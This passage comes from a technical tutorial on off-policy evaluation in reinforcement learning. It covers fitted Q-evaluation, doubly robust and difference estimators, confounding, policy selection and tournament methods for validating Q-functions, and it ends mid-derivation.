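FQE has lower variance, but it can have a bias that is hard to measure. The set of functions it can fit must include the true Q^π. The usual guarantees also require Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. Uehara and colleagues note that a larger network doesn't necessarily help, because the set must also contain the result of applying the equation to each added function. They also cite proofs that including the true Q^π is not enough on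 its own to prevent the error from growing exponentially with the horizon.

Signs that FQE has failed include values that keep growing from round to round, values that exceed the largest possible return, and very different answers when the procedure is repeated with different starting values or network sizes. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of success, since similar networks can make the same mistake. The squared error on held-out targets does not settle which fit is best because, as van der Laan and colleagues explain, it includes the random variation of the targets, which differs from one candidate to another.

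Uehara and colleagues give a bound that shows how poor coverage magnifies a small Bellman error. If we multiply values by 1 − γ to express them as average reward per step, the error in the policy's value is at most the root-mean-square occupancy ratio times the root-mean-square Bellman error on the log. With a root-mean-square ratio of 5, which corresponds to an effective sample size of 4 per cent, a Bellman error of 0.1 could produce a value error of 0.5 per step, or 50 in the total return at γ = 0.99.

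FQE nevertheless does well in practice. According to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022), either simple methods such as FQE or hybrids of regression and weighting typically did best in the comparisons in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted Q-function and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Jiang and Li calculate it backwards from the end of each episode:

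D(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γD(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here ρₜ is the ratio π/μ for the action at step t, V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the target policy's actions, and D is 0 after the end of the episode. The policy's estimated value is the average of D(0) over all episodes.

Suppose the fitted Q-function for the learned policy assigns a value of 15 to both entering at A and going left at B, when the true value of each is 10. If an episode exits at A, ρ = 0 there, so D(0) is 15. If it enters and goes right, ρ = 0 at B, and D(0) is again 15. If it enters and goes left, D at B is 15 + 2 × (10 − 15) = 5, so D(0) is 15 + 2 × (0 + 5 − 15) = −5. The average of D(0) over the 100 episodes is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × (−5) = 10, so the correction removes all of the error. The standard error is 0.87, half that of ordinary importance sampling.

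If the action probabilities are correct and Q̂ comes from separate data, the estimate is unbiased for any Q̂, but its variance depends on how accurate Q̂ is. If the fitted value for enter and left were 30, the standard error would be 3.46, twice as large as with no Q-function. A correction much larger than the original estimate therefore suggests that the Q-function is poor, the weights are unstable, or both.

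To avoid wasting data, we can split the log in two, fit Q̂ on each half, use it to correct the estimate from the other half, and average the results. Jiang and Li tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Their data were 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps from a policy that chose actions at random. For all four target policies, the doubly robust estimator with its best split of the data beat both per-decision and weighted importance sampling on the whole log. In a sailing task, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four target policies.

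A perfect Q-function removes only the variance from the behaviour policy's choice of actions. If left gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, the doubly robust estimate of the learned policy's value still has a standard error of 2 even when Q̂ is exactly right. Jiang and Li proved that, without further assumptions such as the Markov property, no unbiased estimator can remove this variance.

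With the Markov property, we can use occupancy ratios for the correction instead of products of weights:

V^π ≈ average of V̂(s₀) + [1/(1 − γ)] × average of w(s, a) [r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)]

This estimate is called doubly robust because it converges to the right value if either the occupancy ratio or the Q-function does. Its error depends on the product of the errors in the two models. For example, suppose an episode starts in B, the behaviour policy picks each action with equal probability, and the learned policy goes left. If the weight and the Q-value for left are both 10 per cent too high, at 2.2 and 11, using either one alone gives 11. The doubly robust estimate is 11 + 0.5 × 2.2 × (10 − 11) = 9.9, which is 1 per cent below the true value of 10.

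Uehara and colleagues explain that this version has the smallest possible variance in large samples if both models' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a fairly slow rate. This guarantee does not hold if both models are badly wrong. The correction can also add noise. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) shows that its version of the estimator always has a higher variance than the value-function estimate it corrects.

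### When the rule policy collected the data

The log often comes from the rule policy, because it was already running the system. If that policy is deterministic, every episode in the two-state example is an exit. The table shows each method's result for 100 such episodes, where c is the value that FQE initially assigns to entering.

| Method | Rule policy (true value 6) | Learned policy (true value 10) |
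|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or per-decision importance sampling | 6 | 0, with a standard error of 0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 6 | Undefined, 0/0 |
| FQE with a table | 6 | c |
| Doubly robust, using that table | 6 | c, with a standard error of 0 |
| Occupancy ratio | 6 | No finite ratio |

We can measure the rule policy's value from the log, but any value for the learned policy is extrapolation, even if a neural network gives a plausible number for entering. Using the same data and method for both policies therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. We should report coverage for each policy separately. If coverage fails for the learned policy, we should conclude that we cannot rank the two policies from the log.

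Regression can sometimes extrapolate correctly. Suppose a heating log contains valve openings of 20 and 40 per cent, and the learned policy would choose 80 per cent. If the Q-value is linear in the opening, the two logged settings determine the line, and FQE with a linear model gives the right answer at 80 per cent. This is why, as Uehara and colleagues point out, linear regression needs weaker coverage than importance sampling. But if the benefit levels off above 50 per cent, the estimate is too high, and nothing in the log would show the error.

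Continuous actions cause a further problem even when the behaviour policy randomises. A deterministic learned policy might choose a valve opening of exactly 63.2 per cent, which a random policy would almost never pick, so the usual ratio does not exist. One solution is to count nearby openings as matches, though accepting a wider range keeps more data at the expense of more bias. With several valves, close matches on all of them become rare.

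Adding a little randomness to the rule policy helps only slightly. With two actions to choose from, a policy that picks at random 10 per cent of the time deviates from the rule 5 per cent of the time. The learned policy's path needs two deviations in a row, which happens in 1 episode out of 400. We would need about 10,000 episodes to get the 25 matches that the fifty-fifty policy gave us in 100.

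### Hidden causes of the logged actions

All these methods assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose a human operator collected the data. Going left at B yields 20 on good days and 0 on bad days, which are equally common. The operator can tell which kind of day it is, but the log doesn't record it. The operator goes left 80 per cent of the time on good days and 20 per cent on bad days.

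In the log, 80 per cent of the left actions were taken on good days, and the average reward for left is 16. Importance sampling, FQE, the doubly robust estimator and occupancy ratios therefore all estimate the value of left at 16. The learned policy does not observe whether a day is good, so its average reward would be 10. The average weight and the effective sample size look normal because left appears half the time. More data of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

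The best solution is to record the missing information or to randomise some of the actions. Otherwise, we can calculate how far the estimate might be off. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) derives worst-case bounds from a limit, Γ, on the factor by which a hidden cause can change the odds of an action. In the operator example, the odds of going left are 4 to 1 on good days and 1 to 4 on bad days, so Γ would have to be at least 16.

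In one test of that method on simulated data with no hidden cause, the conclusion that one policy was better held for Γ up to 2.78, compared with 1.32 for a simpler bound. The method assumes the hidden cause affects only one decision. It also relies on importance sampling, so it needs good coverage and fairly short episodes. Uehara and colleagues discuss other approaches, including some that use recorded stand-ins for the hidden cause, but warn that their assumptions may be hard to check.

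### Live trials and simulators

If the log has poor coverage or probably contains hidden causes, a short live trial can be more useful than a very large log. We can compare the log's effective sample size with the number of live episodes we could safely run. If left gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, running the learned policy for 100 episodes gives a standard error of 1, compared with about 2 from the fifty-fifty log, so 25 live episodes would be about as precise as the log. Assigning each episode to one of the two policies at random also prevents hidden causes from favouring either.

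A short trial is much less useful for detecting rare failures. If the learned policy fails in 1 per cent of episodes, a trial of 30 episodes has a 74 per cent chance of containing no failures. In a dangerous task, that may be a reason to begin with a simulator, a human supervisor who can intervene, or both. Interventions change the policy under evaluation, so the analysis has to account for them.

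Running a different policy can be a more efficient way to evaluate the target policy than running the target policy itself. *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) derives a data-collecting policy that tries actions more often when their outcomes are more uncertain. Suppose the target policy chooses equally often between a safe action that always earns 5 and a risky one that earns 20 or 0 with equal probability. Its value is 7.5, and 100 ordinary runs estimate it with a standard error of 0.75. If we already know that the safe action earns exactly 5, we can use all 100 runs on the risky action and average its mean reward with 5, which reduces the standard error to 0.5. However, if the assumed 5 is wrong, these runs would not reveal the error.

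A simulator avoids the coverage problem because, as Chen and colleagues note, it can generate transitions from any state and action. We can therefore compare the two policies using repeated runs, as we did to check critics. The simulator may still be wrong, however. If it assigns a reward of 12 for left when the real reward is 10, even a million runs will give 12. Before relying on it, we can simulate the rule policy and compare the results with its real log, although this does not test the simulator in states that only the learned policy visits.

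If no simulator exists, we can fit one to the log. Uehara and colleagues note that such models are easier to tune than Q-functions, because we can check their predictions against the actual next states in held-out data. But when states are complex, such as camera images, predicting the next state can be harder than predicting a value. A fitted simulator also has the same gaps in coverage as its data. Simulation can also be slow. Liu, Chen and Zhang mention a data-centre cooling simulator that takes 10 seconds per step, so a million steps run one after another would take nearly four months.

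## Measuring the difference between two policies

To choose between the rule policy and the learned policy, we need only the difference between their values. *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (2026) makes the same point about online experiments. The difference can be easier or harder to estimate than either value. An error that raises both estimates by 5 cancels when we subtract, but errors in opposite directions add up.

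### The performance difference lemma

A critic for one policy can help us compare it with another. According to the performance difference lemma, which appears in Kakade and Langford (2002), *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, the gain from replacing π with π′ is the sum of π's advantages along the path that π′ takes:

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[A^π(s₀, a₀) + γA^π(s₁, a₁) + γ²A^π(s₂, a₂) + …], with π′ choosing every action

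To prove this, we write the advantage A^π(s, a) as the average of r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s). If we add these terms along a path generated by π′, with the usual discounting, the first step contributes +γV^π(s₁) and the second contributes −γV^π(s₁). These cancel, as do all the later values. This leaves the return of π′ minus V^π(s₀), whose average is the difference in value between the two policies.

In the two-state example, the learned policy enters at A, where the rule policy's advantage for entering is −6. It then goes left at B, where the rule policy's advantage for left is +10. The sum is 4, which matches the difference between the two policies' values, 10 and 6.

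The advantages have to be averaged over the states that the *new* policy visits. The rule policy visits only A, so averaging over its states gives −6 and makes the learned policy look worse. Kakade and Langford call this problem a measure mismatch.

The −6 does correctly predict the effect of a small change. Suppose that at each step the agent follows the learned policy with probability α and the rule policy otherwise. Its expected return is 6(1 − α) + 10α². At α = 0.1 this is 5.5, close to the 5.4 predicted from the −6. The return climbs back to the rule policy's 6 at α = 0.6 and reaches 10 at α = 1.

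The lemma also applies with the two policies swapped. Under the learned policy, exiting at A has an advantage of −4, and the rule policy visits no other state, so the rule policy's value is 4 lower than the learned policy's. In longer tasks, small errors in the advantages can accumulate. At γ = 0.99, a critic that overestimates every advantage by 0.1 overestimates the difference in value by 10 if the task never ends.

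States where the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities contribute nothing to the difference in value, because a policy's advantages average zero over its own actions.

### Covariance between the estimates

Suppose we simulate two heating policies for 100 winter days each. Returns vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 30, so each policy's average return has a standard error of 3. The variance of the difference also depends on the covariance, which measures how far the two errors move together:

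Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If the policies face different days, the errors are independent and the difference has a standard error of √(9 + 9) = 4.24. If they face the same days, cold weather lowers both averages. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is √(9 + 9 − 2 × 0.9 × 9) = 1.34. When two estimates have the same standard error and a correlation above 0.5, their difference has a smaller standard error than either estimate.

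Estimates for two policies can be negatively correlated even when they use the same data. In the 100-episode log, an episode that exits counts only towards the rule policy, and one that enters and goes left counts only towards the learned policy. A log with more exits than expected therefore tends to raise one estimate and lower the other. The estimates have standard errors of 0.6 and 1.73. If they were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 1.83, but the negative covariance raises it to 2.14.

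*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) measured how much covariance matters for choosing the better policy. An A/B test assigns users at random to one of two policies. In simulated tests of two fairly similar policies, comparing the two groups' average rewards picked the worse policy 27 per cent of the time. Importance sampling from one policy's log picked the worse policy 9 per cent of the time, even though it gave a noisier estimate of the other policy's value. This advantage can disappear when the policies are dissimilar, because the importance weights can become very large.

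### Estimating the difference directly

Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate the difference in a single calculation. Their setting has one decision per episode:

Estimated difference = average of w(r − β), where w = [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)]/μ(a | s)

With β = 0, this equals the difference between the two importance-sampling estimates. The benefit is that the spread of the individual terms gives the correct standard error, including the covariance between the two estimates.

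The constant β is a control variate, a quantity we subtract to reduce noise. Each policy's importance weights average 1, so w averages zero and any fixed β leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is lowest at:

β = E[w²r] / E[w²]

To apply this to the two-state task, we treat its three paths as three actions. The weight w is −2 for exiting, 4 for entering and going left, and 0 for entering and going right. The best β is therefore (50 × 4 × 6 + 25 × 16 × 10) / (50 × 4 + 25 × 16) = 8.67. Each episode that exits now contributes −2 × (6 − 8.67) = 5.33, and each that enters and goes left contributes 4 × (10 − 8.67) = 5.33. The average over 100 episodes is still 4, but the standard error falls from 2.14 to 0.23.

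The improvement is this large only because each path always has the same return. If left gave 20 or 0 with equal probability, β would reduce the standard error only from 2.93 to 2.01. Estimating β from the same episodes can also introduce a small bias, which we can avoid by splitting the log, as with the doubly robust estimator.

Jeunen and Ustimenko tested the method on simulated recommendation tasks with 5 to 15 actions, where the version with β had the lowest error and the narrowest intervals. In another simulation, with continuous actions and a true difference of only 0.005, the separate intervals for the two policies overlapped in every setting. Comparing those intervals therefore never detected the difference, although the direct methods could.

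Part of that advantage arises because requiring two separate intervals not to overlap is a very strict test. In the heating example, separate 95 per cent intervals stop overlapping only when the estimated difference exceeds 11.8. A 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero when the estimated difference exceeds 8.3 if the estimates are independent, or 2.6 if their correlation is 0.9.

Jeunen and Ustimenko also used these estimators to train policies for a short-video platform, then ran a two-week live test of each. A policy trained to maximise a lower bound on its own value raised the target metric by 0.04 to 0.27 per cent. One trained to maximise a lower bound on its improvement over the existing policy raised it by 0.14 to 0.32 per cent. These results don't establish that the second policy was better, because the intervals overlap and the policies were tested separately, with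 6.4 million and 14.8 million users.

### Collecting data where the policies disagree

The same idea can make live tests more efficient. Suppose two recommendation policies both show item 1 to 80 per cent of users, but one shows item 2 to the other 20 per cent and the other shows item 3. An ordinary A/B test compares the two groups' average rewards, so random variation in the rewards for item 1 adds noise, even though item 1 contributes nothing to the difference between the policies.

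*Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) treats the whole test as data from one behaviour policy, a mixture of the two policies, and applies the formula above. Item 1 then has a weight of zero. Jeunen proves that, with the best β, the variance is never higher than that of the ordinary comparison. If the policies have no actions in common, the method reduces to the ordinary comparison. Without β, the method became worse than an ordinary A/B test in a simulated ranking task once the policies differed enough.

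Konishi and colleagues derive a similar estimator by comparing each policy with a hypothetical policy between them. With equal groups and β = 0, the two formulas are identical. In their simulations, this method needed 100 to 200 samples to reduce wrong choices to 5 per cent, while the ordinary comparison needed 350 to 400.

We can save more by also changing which actions we try. Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, derive the best behaviour policy for estimating a difference:

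μ(a | s) ∝ |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)| × √E[(r − m(s, a))²]

Here m(s, a) is the predicted reward, which plays the role of β but can vary by state and action. The formula favours actions on which the policies disagree and whose rewards are hard to predict. In the example, if the rewards are equally noisy, half the users see item 2, the other half see item 3, and nobody sees item 1.

This design estimates the difference efficiently but provides no information about item 1, so we can't use it to estimate the value of either policy. It could also give users a bad experience if items 2 and 3 are poor recommendations.

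Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, instead design one behaviour policy to estimate several separate values. For a single decision with expected rewards q(a), it is:

μ(a) ∝ √(π₁(a)²q(a)² + π₂(a)²q(a)² + …)

This minimises the sum of the separate variances, ignoring their covariance. If the items have nearly equal average rewards, it shows item 1 to 74 per cent of users. The table compares the designs when the rewards are also equally noisy and we subtract the average reward. It shows how many users each design needs to match the precision of Gupta and Maji's design with 1,000 users.

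| Data collection and estimate | Share shown item 1 | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test, ordinary comparison of averages | 80% | 25,000 |
| A/B test, weighted by disagreement | 80% | 5,000 |
| Liu and colleagues' design, weighted by disagreement | 74% | 3,800 |
| Gupta and Maji's design | 0% | 1,000 |

The savings were smaller in Gupta and Maji's simulations, which had 25 to 75 actions and policies that overlapped broadly. Their best design needed 39 to 51 per cent as much traffic as an A/B test weighted by disagreement. With 10,000 interactions, it picked the worse policy 5 to 13 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 15 to 23 per cent for the A/B test. The true difference was so small that, even with this design, it was statistically significant less than 40 per cent of the time.

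Liu and colleagues' method also covers tasks with many steps, where it uses an existing log to estimate how much later returns vary. They evaluated ten policies at a time, taken from different points in training. In grid tasks, about 130 episodes from the shared behaviour policy gave the same accuracy as evaluating the ten policies separately with 1,000 episodes in total. Running all ten policies and reusing every episode for each of them took about 1,260 to 1,570 episodes to reach that accuracy. Sharing data therefore helps only if the behaviour policy suits all the target policies.

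### What sequential tasks still require

In a task with one decision, we can ignore the actions on which the policies agree. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) found in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that the same isn't true over several steps, because we still need to know how often the agent reaches the states where the policies disagree.

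In a variation on their example, two policies take the same first action, which leads to state C 97 per cent of the time, D 2 per cent and E 1 per cent. They also act identically in C, where the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. One policy earns 1 in D and 0 in E, and the other earns 0 in D and 1 in E. The first policy is better by 0.01, but only because D is more common than E. Even if we know all the rewards in D and E, we can't rank the policies without learning whether their shared first action leads more often to D or to E.

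We can still avoid estimating what happens in C. If we run the policies separately and compare their average returns, a standard error of 0.005 requires about 40,000 episodes, half from each policy. If we know the rewards in D and E and count how often the agent reaches each, we need about 1,200. Narang and colleagues show that, in their version of the example, the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε for differences of size ε. Their method comes close to this rate, whereas the best earlier guarantee grew as 1/ε².

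The method runs one reference policy to learn which states it visits, then estimates how each of the other policies departs from it. The cost of learning about the reference policy π̄ depends on:

U(π, π̄) = sum over steps of E[(Q^π(s, π(s)) − Q^π(s, π̄(s)))²], over the states π̄ visits

Without the square, U would be the difference in value from the performance difference lemma. In the two-state example, with the rule policy as the reference, only state A contributes to U. The learned policy's Q-values in A differ by 10 − 6 = 4, so U is 4² = 16.

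If the rule policy has already run for a long time, its log can provide this information with almost no extra data collection. We still need data on the actions that only the learned policy would take, such as going left at B, and the states that only it would reach. The full algorithm is also too slow for most practical problems because it considers every candidate policy individually. The extra data collection is unnecessary when actions don't affect which state comes next.

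### Reporting a comparison

A report should give the estimated difference and an interval for it. With importance sampling, we score each episode by subtracting the rule policy's weighted return from the learned policy's. The standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of these scores divided by √n, where n is the number of episodes. Gupta and Maji calculate their standard errors from individual scores in this way.

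For the 100-episode log, the estimated difference is 4, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.2 to 8.2. If we wrongly treated the two estimates as independent, the interval would be 0.4 to 7.6 and appear to rule out a difference of zero. The control variate narrows the correct interval to about 3.5 to 4.5.

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't produce a simple score for each episode, so we can instead draw whole episodes from the log at random with replacement, re-estimate both policies' values on that sample, and record the difference. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies. We must use the same sample for both policies each time to preserve the covariance between their estimates.

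The report should also show which states account for the difference. The performance difference lemma provides a breakdown:

| State | Learned policy's action | Rule policy's advantage | Visits per episode | Contribution | Times in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enter | −6 | 1 | −6 | 50 |
| B | Left | 10 | 1 | +10 | 25 |

The learned policy's lead depends entirely on B, where the log contains 25 examples of the action that policy takes. Without any such examples, the +10 would be an extrapolation.

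The breakdown depends on which policy's advantages we use. If we use the learned policy's advantages and the rule policy's states, A accounts for the whole difference and B does not appear. Both breakdowns give the correct total, so the report should specify which one it uses.

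## Choosing one policy to deploy

Developers usually have more than two policies to compare, because each change to the training algorithm, the network or the length of training produces another candidate. Many candidates come with their own trained critic, but the policy whose critic predicts the highest return is not necessarily the best one to deploy.

Choosing the policy with the highest predicted value often fails because the critics may not estimate the same quantity. An entropy bonus alone could add 19.8 to one critic's values, while a conservative penalty lowers another's. Even if every critic estimated the right quantity, this method would favour the policies whose values were most overestimated.

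### The optimizer's curse

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It has the same cause as maximisation bias in Q-learning, but the maximum is over policies instead of actions.

Suppose the rule policy has a true value of 6 and ten versions of a learned policy each have a true value of 5. The log covers the rule policy well, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.6. Few logged episodes resemble what the learned versions would do, so their estimates each have a standard error of 3. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest of the ten learned estimates averages 9.6. It exceeds the rule policy's estimate more than 98 per cent of the time, and a developer who deploys the policy with the highest estimate then replaces the rule policy with a worse one.

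Each estimate in this example is unbiased, but selecting the highest introduces bias. Estimates from the same log often share some of their error. This shared error can't change which learned version ranks first, but it can change whether that version appears to beat the rule policy.

One remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what we would have expected without it:

Adjusted estimate = prior mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − prior mean)

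Here σ is the standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of true values among similar policies. If learned versions are typically worth 5 with τ = 1, an estimate of 9.6 shrinks to 5 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 5.46, and the developer keeps the rule policy. A credible prior is hard to find. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) also takes a Bayesian approach, estimating a probability distribution for each policy's value and using it to optimise the developer's chosen measure of selection quality.

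Another option is to evaluate the winner again on fresh data. In the example, the new estimate would average 5, and it would reveal the mistake if it were precise enough.

### Experiments on selecting from a log

To test a selection method, researchers estimate each policy's value from a log, run every policy in a simulator to find its true value, and compare the two. Rank correlation measures how well the policy rankings from the estimates and the true values agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Regret at k is the true value of the best policy overall minus that of the best policy among the k with the highest estimates.

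Suppose three policies have estimates of 12, 9 and 7 but true values of 6, 10 and 8. The rank correlation is −0.5. Regret at 1 is 10 − 6 = 4, while regret at 2 is 0, because the top two include the best policy. If a developer can run short live trials of a few policies, regret at k may matter more than the full ranking.

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) ran an early large test in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks. The hardest task involved steering a humanoid body with 56 degrees of freedom using camera images. They used three algorithms: behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions; CRR, which also imitates them but gives more weight to those its critic assigns high values; and D4PG, which only maximises its critic's values.

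The training critics overestimated returns on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies appeared best when they were actually the worst. Re-evaluating the frozen policies with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) greatly reduced the overestimation. With FQE, the rank correlation for policies from behaviour cloning and CRR was above 0.9 on most tasks. The correlation remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, and therefore also for all three algorithms combined. Paine and colleagues reused the training data for FQE, which can itself bias the estimates upward.

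Paine and colleagues also compared ways of summarising a critic. Its average value over the starting states worked best, and its average over all logged states did slightly worse. The average temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between a prediction and its one-step target, ranked policies poorly. They suggest that it reflects the critic's quality more than the policy's.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test, usually called Deep OPE or DOPE, with 10 to 96 policies per task. In one half, the data came from agents that explored widely during training, and the candidate policies were trained on the same data. In the other half, the data came from sources such as human demonstrations and random actions, and the policies were trained separately. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. Using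 a rule policy's log to evaluate a separately trained policy is closer to the second case.

No method in that study came close to perfect selection, and the best one depended on the task and the measure. In the second half, one version of FQE had the lowest error and the lowest regret at 1, but importance sampling ranked the policies better. On some tasks, FQE failed by greatly overestimating poor policies, while a learned simulator failed by giving all the policies similar values.

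These baselines are now outdated. By February 2025, *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) described a 2024 method that learns an energy-based model of the environment as the state of the art on Deep OPE, well ahead of earlier methods. But progress on one benchmark doesn't make selection reliable elsewhere. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) found in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that neither FQE nor their own method consistently beat choosing a policy at random on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest.

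A correct ranking can also become wrong if the environment changes. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies that differed in how strongly they avoided uncertain predictions. The most cautious policy did best when live training continued on the original task, but the least cautious did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal appeared in four other settings. An evaluator can't tell from a log of the original task whether the task will change.

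### Why selection can be as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, selecting the best policy is no easier than off-policy evaluation (OPE), even though selection doesn't require knowing the policy's exact value. Their proof uses a reliable selection method to carry out an evaluation.

In the two-state example, suppose we want the value of entering at A and then following the learned policy, and we know only that it lies between 0 and 16. We create a version of the task with an exit reward of 8 and use the selection method to choose between exiting and entering. If it chooses entering, the value is probably above 8, so we raise the exit reward to 12 and run the method again. Each run halves the range, so four runs narrow it to a width of 1. We can use the same log throughout because we set the exit reward ourselves. If the selection method needed only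 a little data, that data would also be enough for this evaluation, a problem known to be hard.

In the worst case, the required number of episodes grows at least in proportion to A^(H−1)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. A is the number of actions, H is the number of decisions per episode and ε is the acceptable loss. With two actions, going from 10 decisions to 20 multiplies this lower bound by 1,024.

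Any reliable evaluation method can also be used to select a policy. The extra data needed to evaluate many candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number. The usual assumptions that make off-policy evaluation practical, such as good coverage of every candidate, therefore make selection practical.

Choosing a policy can be easy even when estimating its value is hard. If all the candidates have the same value, any choice is correct, even if we don't know that value. If the log shows that one candidate's first action always ends the episode with a reward of 0, and every other candidate earns more, we can reject that candidate without knowing how much more the others earn.

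Another approach chooses among critics, each paired with the policy that picks its highest-rated actions, without estimating each policy's value. It selects the critic that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman optimality equation. This works if one critic is close to Q* and the data cover an optimal policy as well as the candidates. If no critic is close, the method can choose a poor policy over an optimal one. In the two-state task, a critic that multiplies every true optimal value by 100 has a very large Bellman error, but its policy still enters and goes left, which is optimal. A critic that is correct except for valuing exit at 10.5 has a much smaller error, but its policy exits and earns only 6.

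Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues' version, called IBES, trains a regression model to predict each critic's Bellman error and uses held-out data to choose the model's size. On two simple control tasks, it often did better than FQE when data were scarce. FQE typically failed by greatly overestimating one poor policy, while IBES typically failed by choosing a critic with a small Bellman error but a mediocre policy. Using FQE to pick ten candidates and IBES to choose among them did consistently well. In Breakout, IBES tended to choose critics from early in training, when their values and Bellman errors were both still small.

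### Choosing among estimates of one policy's value

FQE has its own settings, such as network size and training length. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that using FQE to tune another algorithm therefore creates a new tuning problem. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) adds that there is no apparent reason to expect the new problem to be easier than the original one.

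When we select a policy, we want the candidate with the highest true value. Tuning FQE for one policy is different because there is only one true value, and we want the most accurate estimate of it. If three networks estimate the learned policy's value at 8, 11 and 30, the third network's higher estimate is not a reason to prefer it.

In a random environment, comparing estimates by their squared TD error on held-out data can favour the wrong one. Suppose that entering now leads with equal probability to a good room, which gives a reward of 20, or a bad room, which gives 0. There is no discounting, so entering is worth 10. Each episode contributes one step of entering and one step in a room. The table compares the correct values with a set of wrong ones.

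| | Correct values | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 10 | 12 |
| Good room | 20 | 16 |
| Bad room | 0 | 6 |
| Mean squared Bellman error | 0 | 13.5 |
| Variance of the target | 50 | 12.5 |
| Mean squared TD error | 50 | 26 |

The last row is the sum of the two above it:

Squared TD error = squared Bellman error + variance of [r + γV(s′)]

The variance term depends on the estimate. The correct values differ by 20 between the rooms and the wrong values by only 10, so the target for entering varies less under the wrong values. This reduction in variance outweighs their Bellman error. More data would not help, because the figures in the table are already exact averages.

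To remove the variance term directly, we would need two independent next states for the same state and action, so that we could multiply two separate errors instead of squaring one. We can sample both from a simulator, but most logs don't contain such pairs. This obstacle is called the double-sampling problem.

### Tournament methods

Tournament methods multiply the TD error by a test function, instead of squaring it, and average the result over the log. The test function depends only on the current state and action. If the Q-function is correct, random variation cancels and the average is zero for every test function, whereas a wrong Q-function gives a non-zero average for some of them. The methods construct these test functions from the other candidates.

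BVFT, an early method from 2021, compares two candidates at a time. It groups state-action pairs whose values are similar under each candidate, then checks whether each candidate's predictions match the average target in each group. The groups have to be narrow enough to separate different values but large enough to average out the noise. With limited data, many groups may contain a single step, and the test becomes the squared TD error again. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that BVFT's results mostly matched those of squared TD error, and Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues saw the same pattern.

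Liu, Zhao and colleagues proposed LSTD-Tournament, which needs no groups. Its score for candidate Qᵢ is:

Score(i) = max over k of | average of Qₖ(s, a) × [Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π)] |

Here Qᵢ(s′, π) is the average of Qᵢ over the target policy's actions in s′, and the candidate with the lowest score wins. In the example, the correct values score 0. The wrong values have average errors of +1 for entering, −4 in the good room and +6 in the bad room. If we weight these errors by the correct values, we get:

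0.5 × 10 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 × (−4) + 0.25 × 0 × 6 = −15

Weighting them by the wrong values gives only −1, so the wrong candidate's score is 15. We don't need to know which candidate the useful test came from, because taking the maximum selects it.

According to the theory, halving the error takes about four times as much data with LSTD-Tournament and sixteen times as much with BVFT. The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament assumes that the true Q-function is among the candidates. The guarantee weakens when two candidates are nearly proportional, which may happen if they come from FQE runs with slightly different settings.

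In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues introduced pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), which uses the *difference* between two candidates, h = Qᵢ − Qⱼ, as the test function:

Score(i) = max over j of { | average of h × [Qᵢ − r − γQᵢ(s′, π)] | − ¼ | average of h × [h − γh(s′, π)] | }

If Qⱼ is the true function, h is exactly the error in Qᵢ, so the test puts the most weight where Qᵢ is most wrong. In the example, h is 2 for entering, −4 in the good room and 6 in the bad room. The first term is:

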